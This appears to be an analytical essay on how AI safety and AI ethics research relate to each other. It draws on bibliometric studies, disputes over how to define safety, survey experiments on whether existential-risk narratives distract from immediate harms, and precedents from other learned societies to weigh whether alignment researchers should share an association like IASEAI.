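Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found more common ground. They compared 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of companies, institutes and individual researchers. The collection includes preprints but not forum posts. Some methods still appeared almost entirely in one field's papers. Ethics researchers often involve affected people in designing a system, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, a method that did not appear in the ethics papers.

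But they also identified seven kinds of risk that both groups study, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Among the overlaps in methods, they were most struck by work on learning people's values and preferences. The two groups often study the same subject for different reasons. Ethics researchers tend to want explanations so that someone can be held responsible for a system's failure, while safety researchers tend to want them to prevent the failure.

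The two fields' abstracts have also grown more alike in language over the years, mainly because safety papers have come to read more like ethics papers. This may reflect shared interests, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform. They also sorted papers by source, so a paper on breaking a chatbot's safeguards counts as ethics if it appeared at an ethics conference. This method would make the fields seem to share more than they do.

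One proposed description of the relationship between AI safety and AI ethics research is "compartmentalized coexistence", in which groups share conferences but talk past each other. This fits the evidence better than a complete split. Safety and ethics researchers publish at many of the same conferences and have several problems in common. But they mostly choose co-authors with the same leaning as themselves, use different evidence, and describe harm in different words.

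### No agreed border around safety

Silva and Oduro also checked their labels against Roytburg and Miller's. They found 4,317 papers in both collections, of which the earlier study had labelled 1,882 as safety. The table shows how Silva and Oduro's first screening classified the same papers:

| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
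| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

Only 27.3 per cent of the safety papers, about 514, still count as safety under the narrower definition. About 583 count as reliability, 604 as general machine learning and 181 as ethics. The figure of 514 may be too high, because the first screening kept doubtful cases. If the later check removed safety papers from this group at its usual rate, about 350 would be left.

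The two pairs of researchers defined safety differently, and neither made a mistake. Roytburg and Miller told Gemini that safety means making advanced systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended. A paper on whether an image classifier copes with fog can count as safety under that definition. Silva and Oduro took their definition from companies' safety frameworks, under which the same paper belongs to reliability. Many of the papers they moved to general machine learning use safety vocabulary in another sense. In "conservative" reinforcement learning, for example, a system avoids actions it has little data about.

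The disagreement affects what the co-authorship network can show. If the matched papers are typical, most people on the network's safety side work on making systems dependable, and alignment researchers are a minority. The 83.1 per cent then mainly describes how often ethics researchers write with a broad group of technical researchers. Alignment researchers could be more or less isolated from ethics than that group as a whole. Silva and Oduro plan to release the narrower labels, so others could find out by recalculating homophily with them.

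Other counts vary just as much. Silva and Oduro put safety's share of conference papers in 2025 at 6.4 per cent, while *Brainrot* (2026), a study of neglected AI risks, puts it at about 12 per cent for a similar set of conferences. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed work, found such a wide range of risks that it proposes treating AI safety as part of technological safety in general. Under the definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, most papers on bias and privacy would also count as safety, so the divide would fall within safety research rather than between two fields.

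The two studies agree more on which papers count as ethics than on which count as safety. They agree on 81.1 per cent of the ethics papers, and on more than 95 per cent of the papers at the main ethics conferences. Having dedicated conferences may have helped ethics researchers settle what belongs to their field, or may just make their papers easier for a language model to recognise. Safety researchers have no equivalent conferences. Among the papers in both collections, roughly three times as many count as safety under Roytburg and Miller's definition as under Silva and Oduro's. The founders of a society for safety researchers would have to choose between these definitions or, like AAAI, let applicants decide for themselves.

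## Whether one association should serve both safety and ethics

One advantage of IASEAI's design is that a combined association does not have to decide where safety ends and ethics begins. The case for a combined association is that safety and ethics researchers share some problems, would have more influence with governments together, and would check each other's work, and that nobody can draw a clean line between present and future harm. All four claims are at least partly true, but they support cooperation more clearly than they support a single association, because two societies can also hold joint meetings and issue joint statements.

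### Shared problems

Roytburg and Miller count human oversight, along with opaque models, among the problems that the fields share. Ethicists ask who is accountable for an automated decision, and safety researchers ask how to supervise very capable systems. Both need somebody who can reliably tell when the system is wrong. Each field also has tools that the other could use. Auditors looking for discrimination could use interpretability methods to examine a model's internals, and safety researchers who want AI to respect human values could learn from ethicists how to involve the people who hold those values.

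Roytburg and Miller also propose a shared benchmark, which a model would pass only if it resisted attempts to break its safeguards and treated social groups equally. Separate tests can miss a conflict between these aims. For instance, a developer could make a chatbot harder to misuse by having it refuse more requests, and not notice that it now refuses speakers of one dialect more often than other users.

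Some people whose main concern is extinction accept this premise too. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on keeping humanity alive, says that most work relevant to that aim is also relevant to smaller problems in safety and ethics, and describes the overlap as a welcome basis for collaboration. A year earlier, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that seeing the two sets of issues as disconnected was a mistake. The overlap is smaller in alignment theory, where an ethicist who works on credit scoring has little to offer someone trying to prove when an agent would let people switch it off.

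### A stronger voice with governments

IASEAI's own reasons are mostly of this kind. CDAC Network says IASEAI's founders wanted to give civil society a voice, and IASEAI's mission statement, as given in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 grant notice, lists shaping policy before promoting research.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, warn that if the two camps keep fighting over which risks deserve attention, governments may manage neither kind. They suggest the camps could ally to pass regulation that covers both while politicians are still interested. Even critics who distrust the safety community might join it on a few measures, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI, though Sætra and Danaher think the chance may be slim.

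Safety researchers may also need the ethicists' subjects to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. Concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If this is right, the public will be more likely to listen to an association that covers those subjects. But some ethicists would resent others using their subject to recruit for a different cause.

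One drawback of a joint voice is that members who disagree about which harms matter most may be able to agree only on statements that few people would dispute.

### Wider scrutiny

*AI Safety for Everyone*, an earlier paper by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, lists three drawbacks of tying safety to existential risk. Doing so may exclude researchers who come to safety for other reasons, mislead the public into thinking that the field is only about extinction, and make people who doubt that risk resist safety measures in general. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh hope that a broader field would attract more money and more people, some of whom would take a fresh look at the arguments about existential risk.

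Their review of 383 papers found eight kinds of risk. The largest group of papers was about noise and outliers in data, and the smallest was about undesirable behaviour, where they put the papers on existential risk. The search method partly explains this result. It selected papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", which brought in a lot of ordinary work on robustness, and it left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The review shows that many kinds of researcher work on safety in a broad sense, but it is weak evidence about whether alignment researchers would do well in an association with all of them.

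Alignment needs readers from outside the field, but belonging to the same association does not make people read each other's work. Roytburg and Miller point out that IASEAI's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics topics in separate tracks. They would like joint tracks, mixed panels of reviewers, and workshops that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together. Mixed panels seem the best option. A co-authorship rule would exclude good papers written only by engineers, and other authors would satisfy it by listing someone who contributed little.

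### Present and future harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that catastrophic and ordinary harms often have the same causes. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. Some predicted catastrophes, such as AI permanently undermining democracy, are larger versions of harms that ethics researchers already study. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposes that the usual label "long-term" no longer be applied to risks that many experts expect within the decade.

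Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude from this continuity that researchers on both kinds of harm should publish in the same places, that AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams, and that the research community should rank projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent. One objection is that work on catastrophes would then lose priority. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it does not.

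An alignment researcher would worry about that suspicion, because ranking projects by expected harm depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. The extinction of 8 billion people has an expected toll of 80 million deaths if its probability is 1 per cent, and of 8,000 if it is one in a million. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay on the conflict, identifies the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as arguably the main difference between the two groups. In a joint body that used such a ranking, the majority's guess about that likelihood would decide the order. One purpose of a specialised society is to keep people working on a problem that most of their colleagues consider unlikely.

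Sætra and Danaher propose borrowing the methods of corporate risk management. The safety and ethics camps would both place each risk on a chart by its likelihood and impact, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A chemical company can deal with spills this year while it plans for the end of its present business, and nobody there thinks that one task discredits the other. The chart would at least show where people disagree. But Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that some critics would refuse to fill it in, because they regard the choice of which risks to list as political.

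### The complaint that "safety" has lost its meaning

Some safety researchers object that the terms "AI safety" and "alignment" have already become too broad for their purposes. In their circles, "AI safety" once meant mainly preventing AI from destroying humanity. Companies then began to use it for filters on offensive language, and "alignment" for training that makes a chatbot helpful and polite. Around 2022, a new word for the original aim, "notkilleveryoneism", usually credited to Yudkowsky, began to circulate on Twitter and LessWrong. The word is a joke, but it has a practical purpose, because companies are unlikely to use it for products such as profanity filters.

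In his essay "AGI Ruin", posted in June 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful system that carried out one decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Given so narrow an aim, most of what ethicists and companies mean by safe behaviour is a refinement for later. Others have tried more sober terms for the narrower field, including "AGI safety" and "existential safety", which ARCHES uses.

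The complaint matters for an association because the use of the word "safety" affects what donors fund and what advice governments get. A donor who gives to "safety" may pay for work that has no bearing on human survival, and a minister who asks whether a model is safe may get answers to two different questions. A combined association would also find it harder to make alignment a distinct discipline, with agreement on its questions, its standards and who can judge the work.

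Ethicists, by contrast, object to defining "safety" too narrowly. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* points out that using the word only for extinction implies that discrimination is not a matter of safety for the people it hurts. The essay also objects to the term "ethics", because some of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI are longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future.

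This confusion is older than IASEAI, and a separate alignment society could do little about how companies use the words. It could still define alignment for its own journal and prizes, which would have some value. A combined association would have to negotiate a definition between groups that both want the term.

### The complaint that safety takes money and attention

The most hostile criticism from the ethics side comes from Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. As Silva explains, the acronym covers transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these overlapping movements inherited eugenic ideas about intelligence, and that they promise a utopia built by superintelligence while warning of an apocalypse if it goes wrong. In their view, the warning becomes a reason to build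 the technology first, and talk of safety lets companies pursue a dangerous project with donors' money and avoid responsibility for the harm they already do.

The history of an idea does not show whether it is true. Someone can reject every movement in the bundle and still worry that developers cannot control very capable systems. The criticism is a stronger reason not to share an association. In 2023 an interviewer asked Tegmark about present dangers such as biometric surveillance. Silva quotes his answer that once we are all extinct, the other issues no longer matter. Since Tegmark's institute is IASEAI's largest known donor, an ethicist thinking of joining could fairly ask whose work would be cut first if money ran short.

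Yet Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks rather than general-purpose systems, because engineers can write safety protocols for well-defined tasks. This is close to the case for "tool AI" that Tegmark made at IASEAI's first conference, so people can evidently support similar policies even when they think very badly of each other's motives.

Other critics are more moderate. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously but argues that extreme positions on superintelligence, hopeful or fearful, get in the way of governing AI well. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* reports that some ethics researchers want the safety side to admit that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real.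 IASEAI could easily make that concession, since it reportedly takes no corporate gifts.

Häggström, who says his own research is mostly on safety, expected safety researchers and ethicists to tell each other to be quiet, but found that such calls come overwhelmingly from ethicists. The safety researchers he talks to rarely object to ethicists' work, only to ethicists' demands that safety researchers stop theirs. His observation may be right, but one would expect the same pattern if safety had more money and publicity, because its researchers would then have less reason to complain.

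### Testing the distraction claim

The claim that safety distracts from present harm assumes a fixed supply of attention and money. Häggström points out that the supply could grow if alarm about one danger made people take AI's effects more seriously in general. Two early studies from 2023 give some support to this idea. Grunewald found that AI ethics gained attention and resources after that spring's open letters on existential risk, though much else was happening at the time. In an experiment by Friedrich, people became more willing to support action on ethical concerns after reading about safety concerns.

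The largest test is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). It reports three online survey experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

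Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The distraction claim predicts that the same headlines would lower the ratings for immediate harms:

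| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

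The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. It is adjusted here because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses. Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from what the distraction claim predicts. The exception, a fall in perceived impact in the second study, narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The fall did not recur in the third study, and a simple average of the two results is a fall of about a sixth of a point on a ten-point scale. Half the participants in the second study were British and none in the third were, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

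The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make members of the public care less about bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes too far in taking them as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. Participants could give every risk a high rating, whereas a minister with limited time or a foundation with a limited budget has to choose. The first two studies also asked people to rank risks, which is closer to such a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their test on the ratings. They also measured opinions soon after a single reading, so the results cannot show what years of coverage do.

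Silva's counts of conference papers bear more directly on the complaint about resources. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, or from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent of all papers at the ten conferences. Safety grew much faster and overtook ethics in 2025. At the general conferences alone, ethics' share fell to 4.2 per cent. So ethics research has grown, but it has become less prominent relative to safety where most machine learning researchers publish. Nobody can tell from the counts whether it would have grown more without the competition.

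It is harder to judge whether safety takes money from ethics. Much of the funding for safety comes from donors who care about extinction and would probably not have funded fairness research instead. The two fields are more likely to compete for officials' time and for jobs at AI companies. The evidence is therefore against the claim that safety generally distracts from ethics, though it may do so in particular institutions.

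### A British institute drops half the subject

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would study serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

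The institute continued to support alignment research after the change. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for outside research that began with about £15 million. But when the institute had to narrow its broad remit, it dropped ethics. Ethicists in a combined association should worry about this more than safety researchers, who kept their funding and got a clearer name.

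A minister cannot change an association's purpose by announcement, as one can with a government institute. IASEAI still has both "safe" and "ethical" in its name. Its members could stop its leaders from dropping either word only if they have a vote.

### Bioethics: a merger that limited its own voice

The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities is the nearest precedent for a planned union. The Society for Health and Human Values, the Society for Bioethics Consultation, and the American Association of Bioethics merged to form it in 1998. Their members included philosophers, doctors, lawyers, literary scholars, and consultants who advise hospitals on hard cases. The merged society has lasted more than 25 years, so people with very different training can share an association.

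Its members soon argued over whether it should take positions on moral questions. They settled on a rule allowing it to speak about academic freedom and professional matters, but not about substantive moral or policy issues. This made sense for a society whose members disagreed about abortion and assisted dying. But if a combined AI association had to adopt a similar rule to keep its members together, it would give up the stronger voice with governments that was a main reason for combining.

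The society has also taken on work that matters mainly to one group. In 2018 it began to certify health care ethics consultants, which is a job for a professional association but of little use to a historian of medicine. A few years earlier, some health humanities scholars had formed their own consortium. Such groups can exist alongside the larger society, and many people belong to both.

### Conservation biology: a society with a cause

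Members of the Society for Conservation Biology share a value as well as a subject. Michael Soulé and his colleagues founded it in 1985, the same year he described the field as a "crisis discipline", whose practitioners may have to act before they know all the facts. He also listed the field's ethical assumptions, including that the diversity of organisms is good. The society has a journal, *Conservation Biology*, and elected officers, and few people would deny that it is a learned society. Wanting to prevent a disaster therefore does not disqualify alignment researchers from forming a learned society, or IASEAI from being one.

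The society's members all wanted to protect nature, but they disagreed about whether scientific papers should advocate for it. The journal's editor, Erica Fleishman, had asked authors to remove policy advocacy from their research papers, and in 2012 the society's board decided to replace her. People disagreed about how much the dispute over advocacy contributed to the decision, but scientists who feared for the journal's independence protested.

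Members of IASEAI disagree about which harms should take priority and how scientists should argue for change. If the association starts a journal, its board should probably not be able to dismiss an editor over the content of papers. The Alignment Journal, whose senior editors approve and remove one another, is a better model in this respect.

### Psychology: researchers who left

American psychologists have tried all three possible designs. Applied psychologists formed their own association in 1937 because they felt the American Psychological Association (APA) neglected them. The two associations merged at the end of the Second World War, and the new APA had divisions for different specialties, each with its own officers. Over the next four decades clinical practice grew enormously, and many research psychologists came to see the APA as a body that defended therapists' livelihoods.

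A group within the American Psychological Association (APA) proposed a reorganisation that would have given scientists more autonomy, but the APA's members voted it down in 1988. On 12 August that year, the reformers founded the American Psychological Society by a vote of 419 to 13. It passed 5,000 members within six months and is now called the Association for Psychological Science. The APA continued, and researchers could belong to both.

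The parallel with AI is imperfect, because the APA split over the interests of an occupation, and ethicists do not earn their living from clients whom alignment researchers might offend. The case is more useful as a warning about sections. Research psychologists already had divisions, officers and programmes at the annual convention, but they lacked enough control over the association's money and public positions. They could not get it because the majority had to approve the change. An alignment section should therefore have those powers from the start, while the groups still need each other.

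### Three designs

The first design is one body for everyone, which is roughly what IASEAI is now. It is best for campaigning on shared demands, such as a right to know when one is talking to a machine, and it suits people whose work crosses the two fields. It does least for alignment as a discipline. Alignment papers seem to make up about a fifth of IASEAI's proceedings. If alignment researchers make up the same share of its members, they number about 400, though the share of papers is only a rough guide. Even if members have votes, a group of that size could not decide who edits a journal or what the association tells governments about alignment.

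Two separate bodies would give each field the most control over its standards, prizes and public statements. An alignment society could survey its members about the probability of losing control of AI and publish the answers without negotiating the wording with anyone else. An ethics society would not have to worry about lending respectability to a cause that some of its members despise. But each would hear mostly from people who already agree with it, and most co-authorships in these fields are already between people of the same leaning. The two societies would need a joint conference or an exchange of reviewers to make up for that. Governments could also exploit disagreements between them.

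In the third design, alignment researchers have a self-governing section within a combined association. This is a familiar arrangement in computing, where ACM's special interest groups elect their own officers and run their own conferences. With 400 members, the section would be twice the size of the median society in Late and colleagues' survey. For the reasons that the psychologists discovered, it would need at least:

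- its own elected officers and a fixed share of its members' dues
- control of its own meeting and prizes, and of any journal it starts
- the right to publish positions on alignment in its own name
- a rule that the association cannot speak on alignment for the section without its consent

The table gives a judgement of how well each design serves the main aims:

| Aim | One body | Two bodies | One body with a section |
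|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning on shared demands | Best | Weak without an alliance | Good |
| Telling governments what alignment researchers think | Weak | Best | Good, if the section can speak for itself |
| Criticism from outside the field | Possible, with mixed review | Weak | Possible, with mixed review |
| Standards and identity for alignment | Weak | Best | Good |
| Protecting ethics from a change of priorities | Weak | Best | Weak, unless ethics has a section too |
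| Low cost of starting | Already exists | Highest | Low |

The fifth aim is easy to overlook when thinking only about alignment. If only alignment had its own section, ethicists would remain in the general membership without similar protection. They would be right to ask for a section on the same terms, with the association as a whole doing the joint work.

Alignment researchers could also ask for a section in AAAI, which already has elections, secure income and a conference with an alignment track. They would lose the formal link with ethics and with campaigners, which some would see as an advantage. In either association, a section would be easier to undo than a new society or a full merger. If the section failed, its members would already have officers, a meeting and some money of their own, which is most of what they would need to leave.
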